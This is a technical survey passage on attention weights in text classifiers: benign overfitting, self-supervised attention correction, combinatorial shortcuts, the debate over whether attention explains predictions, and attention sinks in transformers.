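People also mislabel some training texts, and a network can learn these mistakes. In benign overfitting, a network reproduces even the wrong labels in its training set and still labels new texts well. Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* that attention can do this by focusing on different words in different training texts.

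In their model, each text has one signal token, which determines the correct label, and several noise tokens with random vectors. The vectors have so many dimensions that the noise in one text hardly resembles the noise in another, so the network can use it to recognize individual texts. A small fraction of the labels is wrong. After two large steps of gradient descent from zero, the classifier reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, and makes almost no errors on new texts with correct labels. In the mislabelled training texts, nearly all attention goes to the noise, more than 99.9% for texts of five tokens according to the theorem's bound. In correctly labelled texts, the signal token gets at least an even share, provided the training set is large enough and the vectors have enough dimensions.

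The proof requires a minimum signal-to-noise ratio that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training texts, so four times as many texts allow a signal half as strong. Below this minimum, the smallest set of weights that fits the training data generalizes poorly.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, keep the output layer fixed, so only attention can adapt to wrong labels. Each of their texts contains a confusing token with a weak signal for the opposite label, like a word of praise in a bad review. They simulated 20 training texts of eight tokens each, with 20% wrong labels. The signal-to-noise ratios below follow from the settings they report.

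| Signal-to-noise ratio | Accuracy on training labels | Accuracy on new texts | Where attention went in mislabelled training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.87 | The confusing token or pure noise |
| 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.0 | The confusing token |
| 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | The signal token |

Their theorem shows that, in the middle case, the classifier fits the training labels early but needs exponentially longer to label new texts well. A perfect training score therefore does not mean that attention has finished learning.

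Sakamoto and Sato also retrained BERT's last attention layer on real texts with 10% wrong labels. On AG News, a dataset of news articles labelled by topic, the training loss stayed at zero while accuracy on new articles fell from 83.6% with 20 training articles to 77.6% with 1,000. They interpret this as harmful overfitting. Accuracy may have fallen because the larger training sets contained more wrong labels to fit.

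A high weight on a noise word in a training text may come from one wrong label, and attention may still favour the right words in new texts. This matters for the corrections described next, because they take their targets from training texts.

### Masking the most attended word

*Progressive Self-Supervised Attention Learning for Aspect-Level Sentiment Analysis* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied classifiers that take a sentence and one thing it mentions, called the aspect, and label the opinion expressed about it as positive, negative or neutral. The training sets were small, with 2,292 examples from laptop reviews, 3,591 from restaurant reviews and 6,257 from Twitter.

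One paper reports that attention concentrated on a few frequent sentiment words. "Small" often occurs in negative restaurant reviews, so a classifier may rely on it and neglect "crowded". It then labels "At lunch time, the place is crowded" as positive, and a sentence praising a small, quiet place to study as negative. The paper gives examples like these but doesn't measure how common the error is, and it presents the frequency explanation as speculation.

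Their correction makes the classifier find the neglected words itself. After ordinary training, the classifier labels every training sentence again. If its attention within a sentence is concentrated enough, the method extracts the word with the highest weight. The word joins an "active" group if the classifier labelled the sentence correctly and a "misleading" group if it didn't. The method then replaces the word with a mask, continues training on the masked sentences and repeats the process, up to five times. The table follows a sentence that Choi and colleagues also discuss, "The place is small and crowded but the service is quick", with "place" as the aspect and a negative label.

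| Round | Words already masked | Prediction | Entropy of attention | Word extracted | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | negative | 2.38 | small | active |
| 2 | small | negative | 2.59 | crowded | active |
| 3 | small, crowded | positive | 2.66 | quick | misleading |
| 4 | small, crowded, quick | negative | 3.07 | none | |

Entropy, −Σ_j α_j log α_j, is low when a few words hold most of the attention weight and high when the weight is spread out. The loop stops once entropy reaches 3.0. The classifier then trains on the original sentences with an added penalty for the distance between its attention weights and target weights. Active words share the target weight equally, so "small" and "crowded" get 0.5 each, and "quick" gets 0. This tends to shift weight from words the loop found first to those it found later.

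The entropy threshold does not stop extraction in short sentences, however evenly attention is spread. The entropies must be in bits, because a sentence of 12 tokens cannot reach 3.07 with natural logarithms. Eight equally weighted words have an entropy of 3 bits, so in a sentence of fewer than eight words the loop extracts a word even if attention weights them all equally. One of the two classifiers used a threshold of 4.0, which a sentence of fewer than 16 words can never reach. The restaurant sentences average 16 words, so in many of them the loop must have extracted words until it ran out of rounds.

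Tang and colleagues tested two classifiers, a memory network and a version of TNet in which they replaced the last layer with an attention layer. The memory network compares the aspect with each word's vector and has no encoder. TNet passes the words through bidirectional LSTMs. The figures are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Classifier | Laptops | Restaurants | Twitter |
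|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 63.28 | 65.88 | 66.17 |
| with extra training only | 63.31 | 65.86 | 66.18 |
| with misleading words only | 64.37 | 68.40 | 67.20 |
| with active words only | 64.61 | 68.59 | 67.47 |
| with both | 65.24 | 69.15 | 67.88 |
| TNet, original last layer | 71.82 | 71.70 | 76.82 |
| TNet with attention | 71.21 | 71.15 | 76.53 |
| with extra training only | 71.44 | 71.01 | 76.58 |
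| with both | 73.84 | 72.90 | 77.72 |

The correction involves six more rounds of training. In the extra-training rows, which serve as a control, the same six rounds without the correction changed the scores by at most 0.23 points. Stopping training too soon therefore doesn't explain the fault in these classifiers. A shortage of data, or the way the data distribute words over labels, is the more likely cause.

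The full correction raised macro-F1 by 1.2 to 3.3 points over the same classifier without it. It also classified 8 to 16 more test examples correctly per dataset. Tang and colleagues resampled the test set 1,000 times and found the improvements significant. This procedure accounts for the choice of test examples but not for differences between training runs.

Before the correction, a classifier labelled a test sentence complaining about an "uncomfortable" folding chair as neutral. "Uncomfortable" occurs in only two training sentences, both negative. The correction raised the word's weight in the test sentence from 0.006 to 0.294, and the classifier then labelled the sentence correctly. In another test sentence, about slow food and "cute waiters", the weight on "cute" fell from 0.109 to 0.006, and the classifier stopped labelling the opinion of the food as positive.

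Both changes match what a person would choose. But half of all neutral words seen in two texts of a balanced two-label set would, by chance, appear under only one label, as "uncomfortable" does. The classifiers started from GloVe vectors, pretrained on other text, which may place "uncomfortable" near more common negative words. This could help the classifiers distinguish it from a neutral word that appears under one label by chance, though the experiments do not isolate the effect of the pretrained vectors.

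In *Enhanced Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Models with Progressive Self-supervised Attention Learning*, Su, Tang and colleagues (2021) also tried having the loop rank words by gradient, that is, by how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's vector, because a high attention weight need not mean a large effect. This better ranking made little difference for the memory network, where the scores that Feng and colleagues quote from the two papers differ by at most 0.3 points. Su and colleagues also extended the method to BERT by adding an attention layer on top of it.

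### Measuring how much noise each word tolerates

Feng and colleagues argue that masking exaggerates the importance of minor words because sentences with masked or deleted words differ from the training data. They also object that the masking loop gives every active word the same target. They instead add random noise to all the word vectors at once and measure how much noise each vector can receive before the classifier's behavior changes.

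The classifier stays fixed during this step. Each word j gets noise of its own size σ_j, and an optimizer adjusts the sizes for one sentence at a time to minimize

‖H′ − H‖² + ‖y′ − y‖² − λ Σ_j log σ_j

Here H is the vector from which the classifier predicts, y is its prediction, and the primes mark their values with noise. The first two terms keep the sentence's representation and label nearly unchanged, and the last rewards larger noise. (The paper prints the last term with a misplaced minus sign inside the logarithm.) A word that tolerates little noise must matter to the result. The attention target is

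target_j = softmax(1 − σ_j / max σ)

If "wonderful" tolerates a tenth as much noise as "the", the softmax takes 0.9 for "wonderful" and 0 for "the", and its outputs become the target attention weights. The classifier then trains again with a penalty for the distance between its attention weights and these targets, and the process can repeat.

As with McGuire and Tomuro's eye-tracking targets, no word's target can be more than 2.7 times another's. In a 19-word sentence, the average length in the Stanford film reviews, the most important word's target is at most 13%, compared with 5% for an even share. Much of the penalty therefore pushes attention toward an even spread. The comparisons do not include a control with perfectly even targets, which would show how much of the gain comes from the noise measurements.

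Feng and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets. Seven of them cover sentences or whole documents, including film reviews, product reviews and types of question. The average accuracies on those seven were:

| Classifier | Labels only | With noise-based targets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM with attention | 82.20 | 83.65 | 1.45 |
| BERT, small | 88.53 | 89.92 | 1.39 |
| ELECTRA, small | 90.74 | 91.79 | 1.05 |
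| BERT, base | 91.71 | 92.55 | 0.84 |
| DeBERTa, base | 91.82 | 92.43 | 0.61 |
| ELECTRA, base | 93.44 | 94.06 | 0.62 |

ELECTRA and DeBERTa are transformers similar to BERT. Accuracy rose for every classifier on every dataset, which is stronger evidence than any single gain. However, the corrected classifiers could use any of 24 combinations of penalty strength and number of repetitions for each dataset, an option the uncorrected ones lacked.

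The other three datasets are the ones Tang and colleagues used. Macro-F1 for the memory network rose by 5.0 points on restaurants, 5.2 on laptops and 3.4 on Twitter, compared with 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7 for the masking loop. The two papers' baselines differ, however, and Feng and colleagues' uncorrected memory network was already more accurate on restaurants and laptops than Tang and colleagues' corrected one. A BERT classifier gained only 0.1 to 0.2 points on the same data.

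Feng and colleagues also tried gradient-based targets, which lowered the memory network's macro-F1 on restaurant reviews from 65.89 to 60.06. They conclude that a signal that helps interpret a model does not necessarily improve it.

Pretraining on large amounts of text may already have relieved much of the attention bias in transformers. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) offers one reason why labels alone may not do so. If the classifier averages the outputs for all words, the result is the same whether every word attends only to itself or equally to all the others, so training on labels does not push attention from one pattern to the other. Training the network to reconstruct its input does distinguish them. The proof covers a simplified network whose attention scores do not depend on the input, and it concerns how words attend to each other, not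 which words decide the label.

### Feedback from deleted words in large transformers

Attention calibration by task-space sensitivity feedback extends these ideas to large language models. It treats each word's attention weight as the probability of choosing that word for deletion, removes a few words, and measures how much the result changes. A reinforcement-learning rule then raises the probability, and so the attention weight, of the words whose removal mattered. The method updates only the layers that compute attention, which hold about 3% of RoBERTa's parameters.

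Its developers tested it on RoBERTa and on seven language models with between 6 and 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 2, Llama 3, ChatGLM3, ChatGLM4 and OPT. The datasets covered news topics, film reviews, spam and malicious web requests. Accuracy rose in every case, with the largest gains where it had been low to begin with. On the Stanford film reviews, Llama 3 improved from 75.2% to 84.0%, still below the 91.7% that Feng and colleagues report for an uncorrected BERT.

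In a control for the RoBERTa experiments, deleting random words lowered accuracy on the Stanford reviews from 86.3% to 85.9%, while the full method raised it to 87.0%, so exposure to damaged sentences does not explain the gain. The method normally gives more influence to attention heads that concentrate on a few words, and the gain depends on this weighting. With a plain average over heads, accuracy was 82.6%, which is worse than with no correction.

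On 100 review sentences, the three words with the highest weights also matched the three that annotators chose more closely, with intersection over union rising from 0.43 for ordinary attention to 0.68. This is evidence that the weights are plausible, though the sample is small.

### Can a classifier that attends wrongly correct itself?

The toy classifier from the beginning gives "soup" more than half of its attention in "this soup was simply wonderful", although only "wonderful" has any polarity. The table shows what each method would produce for this example. The masking column assumes the loop stops after two rounds without retraining, and the noise column assumes small amounts of noise. The last column gives the size of the change in the probability of "positive" when one word is removed.

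| Word | Attention weight | Target from masking | Target from noise | Change when deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| wonderful | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| each other word | 0.08 | none | 0.13 | 0.01 |

All three methods rate "soup" almost as highly as "wonderful" because the misplaced attention makes an uninformative word look important. The masking loop puts "soup" in the active group because it finds the word first and the prediction is correct. Noise in the vector for "soup" affects the prediction because the word has so much weight. Deleting "soup" changes the prediction because it frees that weight for "wonderful".

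The targets are still better than the weights they replace. With the polarities unchanged, the noise target would raise the probability of the correct label from 0.70 to 0.78, and the masking target would raise it to 0.88. A classifier that attends to the wrong words can therefore partly correct itself, as long as it already assigns "wonderful" a positive polarity.

Methods that correct attention using what the classifier has learned cannot do so if the classifier has learned something wrong. One version of the classifier learned from a coincidence that "soup" is positive. Deleting "soup" lowers its probability of a positive label from 0.79 to 0.62, while deleting "wonderful" raises it slightly, to 0.81. Each method would therefore still treat "soup" as an important word.

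The masking loop's only outside information is the labels, which it uses to identify misleading words. This worked for "cute" because the word was mostly positive but also occurred in neutral and negative sentences, where it could cause errors. The loop would miss "Tuesday", because all five reviews containing the word are positive and it never pulls a training sentence toward the wrong label. Mislabelled sentences are a worse problem, because once the classifier has memorized a wrong label through a noise word, the loop counts the prediction as correct and adds the noise word to the active group.

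Feng and colleagues found evidence of this limit when they trained BERT on between 0.1% and 10% of the data, with and without their correction. The correction helped most between about 0.5% and 5%. They explain that with less data, the starting classifier was too poor to produce meaningful targets, and with more data, there was little left to correct.

Tang and colleagues' gains came from sentences the classifier had already trained on. A fairer way to get targets would be to split the training set and let a classifier trained on one part choose the words in the other. "Tuesday" would then sometimes appear in a negative review that the classifier had not seen, cause an error, and be put in the misleading group.

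## Accurate classifiers that attend to punctuation and other uninformative words

Small classifiers got better attention weights from corrections they computed themselves, which suggests that their attention was not fully trained. But fully trained attention can also focus on commas. Training rewards only correct labels, and many different sets of attention weights lead to the same label, so training may stop changing the weights once the labels are right. If that is the cause, more data or longer training will not fix the problem.

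### When the weights themselves carry the label

Suppose every review in a training set contains one comma and one full stop. Neither mark has anything to do with sentiment, but a classifier can use them as signals by putting most of the attention weight on the comma if the review is positive and on the full stop if it is negative. The table shows such a classifier on two invented reviews. The comma has a polarity score of 4, the full stop has −4, and every word has 0.

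| Review | Weight on comma | Weight on full stop | Weight on each word | Sentence score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fresh, warm bread." | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| "stale, cold bread." | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Either, with equal weights | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |

The classifier has learned that "fresh" is good and "stale" is bad, but it uses this only to compute the attention scores. The output layer's prediction depends only on which punctuation mark receives the weight. A heat map would highlight the comma, and a test that changes the weights would also identify the comma as important. Setting its weight to zero and rescaling the rest lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.27, while doing the same to "fresh" gives 0.96.

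In the GPT-2 and Pythia models described earlier, the comma's vector encoded the sentiment of the words before it. In this toy classifier, the comma's vector is the same in every review, and the size of its attention weight encodes the sentiment instead. This requires attention scores that depend on the whole text, so a classifier with a fixed query and no encoder cannot do it.

Training can arrive at this arrangement from a small chance difference in starting polarities. Suppose the comma starts with a polarity of 0.1 and the full stop with −0.1, and all weights are equal. By the formula for the push on an attention score, the comma gains attention in positive reviews and loses it in negative ones, and the full stop does the opposite. Once the comma has a weight of 0.25 in positive reviews and 0.15 in negative ones, the pushes on its polarity no longer cancel. One positive and one negative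 review together give a net push of about 0.05, so the polarity grows, which in turn draws more attention. "Fresh" can also gain polarity and attention, but it gets a push only from the few reviews that contain it, while the comma gets one from every review.

### The shortcut in film-review classifiers

*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls this a combinatorial shortcut and gives the example of a classifier that highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one.

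They explain the shortcut by comparing attention with an experiment. Ideally, the weights m for a text x would be the ones that best predict the label y from the weighted words:

m* = argmin_m L(E(Y | x ⊙ m), y)

Here x ⊙ m is the text with each word multiplied by its weight, E(Y | x ⊙ m) is the expected label given that weighted text, and L is the loss. The later layers of the network could learn this expectation without bias if weights were assigned to texts at random, but the attention layer computes the weights from the text. Bai and colleagues compare this to judging the health effects of uranium mining by how long miners live. Mining can look harmless because miners are stronger than average to begin with. Similarly, heavily weighted commas in the toy classifier occur mostly in positive reviews, so the output layer learns to treat them as a sign of a positive review.

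To show that this happens in practice, they trained classifiers on IMDB film reviews, each with four meaningless tokens added: "A", "B", "C" and "D". The attention layer computed its query from the whole review but could give weight only to the review's first five tokens and the four added ones. The next part of the network either summed the weighted vectors or passed them through a trainable encoder that takes account of position. The table gives the added tokens' share of attention in the training reviews, averaged over ten runs.

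| Next part of the network | True label | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | positive | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 68.3% |
| Sum | negative | 0.1% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 18.5% | 93.5% |
| Encoder | positive | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 17.0% |
| Encoder | negative | 1.3% | 20.2% | 50.4% | 13.3% | 85.2% |

Evenly spread attention would put 44% on the four added tokens. The more telling result is that their weights differ sharply by label, although all four occur in every review. "A" acted like the comma, and the other three acted like the full stop. This pattern stayed the same across runs, probably because "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad" in the pretrained GloVe vectors, while the other three are slightly closer to "bad". The toy classifier also started from a small accidental difference of this kind.

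The setup strongly encourages the shortcut. The attention layer had information from the whole film review but could attend only to the first five tokens, which rarely reveal the verdict. The experiment shows that a classifier can learn the shortcut, but not that ordinary classifiers, which can attend to every word, often use it.

### Two remedies for the shortcut

Bai and colleagues' first remedy, random attention pretraining, trains the later layers with random attention weights, so that the weights carry no information. It then freezes those layers and trains only the attention layer. However, there are far too many possible sets of weights to cover, and most are useless.

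The second remedy keeps ordinary training but multiplies the loss on each text by P(y) / P(y | m), where P(y) is how common the label is and P(y | m) is how likely it is given the attention weights alone. A small extra classifier estimates P(y | m) during training. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 90% of those with most attention on the comma are positive. Among these, each positive review then counts 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 times, and each negative one counts 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times. The positive and negative reviews now count equally in total, so attention to the comma no longer predicts the label. The method needs some negative reviews with most attention on the comma, because otherwise there would be none to count more.

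| Method | Sum: positive | Sum: negative | Encoder: positive | Encoder: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.3% | 93.5% | 17.0% | 85.2% |
| Random attention pretraining | 6.9% | 20.6% | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| Reweighted loss | 6.5% | 6.7% | 20.5% | 20.8% |

Both remedies moved most of the attention off the added tokens. With the encoder, reweighting raised their share of attention in positive reviews from 17.0% to 20.5%, but it removed the signal by making the share nearly the same for both labels.

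Bai and colleagues then tested the remedies on L2X, a method that explains another model by picking a few words from each text, ten for IMDB and five for Yelp. They gave the explained model only those words and measured how often it repeated its original prediction. Plain L2X reached 89.2% on IMDB and 88.2% on Yelp. When L2X also received the model's prediction as input, which should make its task easier, the figures fell to 48.8% and 77.8%. L2X could then encode that prediction in its choice of words, and it often picked words like "and" that gave the explained model no useful information. Random pretraining raised the figures to 97.1% and 99.0%, and reweighting raised them to 94.3% and 87.7%.

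These gains in faithfulness do not show that removing the shortcut makes a classifier more accurate. There is no strong reason to expect it to, since a classifier that passes information through punctuation can still label texts correctly.

### Changing the weights of trained classifiers

Two years earlier, in *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether a trained classifier's attention weights show what it relies on. Their main classifiers used a bidirectional LSTM with attention on top. They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and leave-one-out (how much the prediction changes without the word). The table shows Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they agree on none. Ranges cover the two labels.

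| Task | LSTM: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | No mixing between words: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News, business or world | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

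A τ of 0.4 means that attention and the gradient order 70% of word pairs the same way. Jain and Wallace concede that gradients are not ground truth either, and that many irrelevant words may add noise to τ. But the same noise would affect the classifiers without mixing, where attention and the gradient agree much more closely. On nearly every dataset, gradients and leave-one-out also agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

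Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the classifier gave a high weight to "waste", but they found other weights that emphasized "was" and produced the same output, a probability of 0.01 for "positive". Shuffling the review's weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was the hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few telltale words decide the label and moving weight away from them changed the prediction.

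Combinatorial shortcuts cannot explain why shuffling the weights had so little effect. In the toy classifier, a shuffle moves the large weight from the comma to a word three times in five, which lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.50. One time in five it moves the weight to the full stop, which reverses the label. A better explanation is that the encoder has spread the evidence across the text. If every vector in a negative review has a polarity between −4 and −6, the probability of "negative" lies between 0.982 and 0.998 whatever the weights are. Both mechanisms allow accurate classifiers to attend to commas, but the weights determine the label only with combinatorial shortcuts.

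Serrano and Smith, working independently, also changed the weights after training, on datasets with five or ten labels. Their main classifiers had a final attention layer over sentences. They set the highest weight to zero and rescaled the rest, and separately did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Depending on the dataset, the predicted label stayed the same in both tests for 84% to 90% of test texts. For 8% to 12%, it changed only when the highest weight was removed.

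The removal test described earlier was also run with items removed in order of gradient instead of attention. For every classifier with an encoder, the texts in which the gradient order changed the label sooner outnumbered those in which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In classifiers without an encoder, attention was generally as good a guide as the gradient or better, but those classifiers were less accurate. With attention directly over words, leaving out the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 72.3% on Yahoo questions and from 56.6% to 50.2% on Amazon reviews.

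### Training a classifier to attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but disputed the conclusions drawn from the changed weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights by hand, separately for each text, so no trained attention layer had produced them. An average IMDB review has 179 words and the classifier outputs a single number, so it is unsurprising that some other set of weights gives the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

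They first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training the same LSTM with equal weights on every word. They then trained an adversary, a classifier rewarded for matching the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. Unlike Jain and Wallace's alternatives, the adversary's weights come from one attention layer that has to work for all texts. The last column of the table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights, which ranges from 0 to 0.69. Moving 58% of the weight to words that had none gives a divergence of 0.40.

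| Task | F1, learned attention | F1, equal weights | F1, adversary | Distance between the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 77.5 | 70.6 | 77.5 | 0.41 |
| Type of anemia | 93.8 | 89.9 | 94.2 | 0.48 |
| Stanford film reviews | 83.1 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 0.51 |
| IMDB | 90.2 | 87.9 | 90.6 | 0.41 |
| AG News | 96.4 | 96.0 | not tested | |
| 20 Newsgroups | 94.2 | 93.4 | not tested | |

Equal attention weights lowered scores by less than a point on three of the six tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news tasks for this reason, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the other four, the adversarial model used very different weights from the original and did about as well, so a classifier can be accurate without attending to the words that ordinary training picks out.

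They then tested whether the weights were any use outside the network that had produced them. A simple classifier that sees each word without its neighbors received the weights from outside and learned everything else itself. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anemia | Stanford film reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
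| Learned by the simple classifier | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| Original LSTM classifier | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| Adversary | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The original weights were the best guide for a classifier without an encoder on three tasks and practically tied for best on the fourth, so ordinary training had found informative words. The adversary's weights were much worse than equal weights on both film-review sets. The IMDB adversary in this test still scored 90.5 in its own network, where the encoder had presumably spread the evidence.

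The two papers therefore disagree less than you would expect from their titles. Jain and Wallace showed that the weights of an LSTM classifier do not determine its prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed this by training an adversarial model. But that model attended to different words because its training rewarded it for doing so. If accuracy did not constrain the weights at all, ordinary training would produce different weights each time. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the original design from eight random starting points, the weights were much the same each time on the Stanford reviews. They varied widely on hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis, perhaps because no particular word in such notes proves that the patient does not have the disease.

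Attention seems less constrained in two-label classification than in other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes a failed attempt to train adversaries with different attention weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) provides further evidence that a classifier can be accurate while attending to irrelevant words.

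### Why transformers give weight to separators and first tokens

In transformers, attention often settles on uninformative tokens without being rewarded for it. BERT puts a separator token, SEP, at the end of each text. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that SEP received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. In the last layers, much of the attention went to full stops and commas. Fine-tuning for a task does not remove the pattern. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found that in fine-tuned models, the CLS token attended most to SEP in the last layer on most tasks, and to punctuation on the other three.

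Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to the sink when the head's function doesn't apply to the current word. One head in layer 8, for example, links the objects of verbs to their verbs, and for words that are not nouns it mostly attends to SEP. The weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot give every token zero weight, but it can put most of its weight on a token that adds almost nothing to the result. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on SEP, whose vector has a length of 0.1, and 0.1 on "wonderful", whose vector has a length of 4. SEP then contributes 0.09 and "wonderful" contributes 0.4, although a heat map would show nearly all the weight on SEP. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, notes that weighting attention by the length of the vectors makes special tokens look less important.

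In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that for some tasks no accurate softmax transformer can avoid a sink, a token that takes nearly all the attention weight. The proof uses a task in which a model reads a sequence that starts with a fixed marker and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker, and everywhere else it must output zero. If a one-layer model gave weight to ordinary tokens where it should output zero, it would have to shrink their vectors to almost nothing, and then it could not average those vectors at the trigger. It must therefore put nearly all the weight on the marker, whose vector can be zero. For networks with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink at one position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also showed that attention can solve the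 task without a sink if its weights need not sum to 1.

Language models that generate text usually use the first token as the sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this protects them from over-mixing, in which successive layers of attention make the vectors of different tokens increasingly alike. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the change spread much further through Gemma 7B without its usual first token than with it. Larger models and longer texts mix more, so they should need stronger sinks. In the smallest Llama 3.1 model, 46% of heads gave the first token more than 0.8 of their weight on average, compared with 78% in the largest.

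Barbero and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch and found no sinks at the start, but sinks grew as training went on. Models trained on passages of 128 tokens developed almost none, while those trained on longer passages developed many and reached a similar loss. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, likewise describe sinks as appearing only after enough training on enough data. If insufficient learning were the cause, weight on uninformative tokens should instead fall as training continues.

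It is not settled whether every sink is idle. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a competing view, in which the model stores information at the sink and collects it later. Clark and colleagues had doubted this for BERT, because SEP gave more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other SEP token, which left little chance to gather information about the text. In image models, *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) counts a sink as idle if its vector is at most 0.2 times as long as the average for other tokens, and as passing on information if it is at least half as long. The same measurement on a text classifier would show whether a high weight on SEP can be ignored.

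### Do sinks affect the label?

An idle sink should hardly affect a classifier's accuracy. Clark and colleagues found that from layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to SEP barely changed BERT's output, though they tested the prediction of hidden words, not classification. Removing a sink altogether can have a large effect. One of Barbero and colleagues' models, trained with a fixed marker at the start of every passage, had a loss of 2.69 with the marker and 7.56 without it. Trying to correct such a classifier by forbidding attention to uninformative tokens could therefore seriously damage it.

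Changing how much attention goes to sinks, which are uninformative tokens, can also improve results. *CTR-Sink* (2025) adds special sink tokens to RoBERTa's input, after which the model predicts more accurately whether a user will click on an item. *ZeroTuning* (2025) rescales the attention to the first token of a trained language model and improves its performance on a wide range of tasks without further training. The improvement in RoBERTa came from adding sinks, so less weight on uninformative tokens isn't always better.

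Sinks also complicate comparisons with the words people highlight, because people never highlight a separator. Researchers often leave out special tokens and rescale the remaining weights. If an idle head gives SEP 0.95 and "soup" 0.03, rescaling raises "soup" to 0.6. The head then appears to focus on the wrong word, although it was contributing almost nothing. One way to remove the sink is to add a gate, a learned factor that lets a head reduce its output to nothing, so that it no longer needs a token on which to put unused weight.

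## Small and unbalanced training sets taught with highlighted words

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, introduced the idea of training a classifier on the words people highlight. They trained a support vector machine, with one weight per word, to be less confident of a film review's label when a highlighted phrase was deleted. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, or about 7 more reviews classified correctly in a test set of 200.

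Highlights should help most when training texts are scarce, because neutral words can look informative by chance in a small set and a person can rule those words out. Marking the words takes human effort, so later work has tried to get the same benefit with fewer highlights.

### Marking a vocabulary instead of every review

Choi and colleagues compare two ways to collect human targets for attention. Annotators can read every training text and highlight the words that justify its label, or they can go through the vocabulary once and mark the words that matter for the task as a whole. Marking the vocabulary leaves far fewer words to consider:

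| Dataset | Words in the training texts | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford film reviews | 208,000 | 16,000 |
| IMDB film reviews | 5,000,000 | 124,000 |
| Baseball or hockey newsgroup posts | 232,000 | 22,000 |

These counts overstate the time saved, because a person highlighting a review reads it and marks a few phrases rather than deciding on each word separately. In the experiments, though, the vocabulary required no manual labeling, because Choi and colleagues took the sentiment words from SentiWordNet, a public lexicon, and used a program that recognizes names for the newsgroup posts.

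The drawback is that a word has the same mark in every text, even where it points to the wrong label, as "quick" does in the negative review of the crowded restaurant.

### Testing each mark against the prediction

To adapt the marks to individual texts, Choi and colleagues ask what the classifier would have predicted if a marked word had received no attention. Their procedure, SANA, has five steps:

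1. Give every marked word a mark of 1 and every other word 0, and turn the marks into target weights with the multiplier of 3 and the softmax described earlier. Train the classifier on the labels and these targets.
2. In each training text, set the attention weight of one marked word to zero, rescale the other weights to sum to 1, and recompute the prediction from the same word vectors. Do this for each marked word in turn.
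3. Add up the absolute changes in the label probabilities and halve the sum. With two labels, this is simply the change in the probability of either one.
4. If the result is below 0.3, halve the word's mark in that text.
5. Double the multiplier, compute new targets, and train again, for up to five rounds.

(The paper prints the factor in step 4 as both 0.5 and 2.0, but only 0.5 lowers a mark.)

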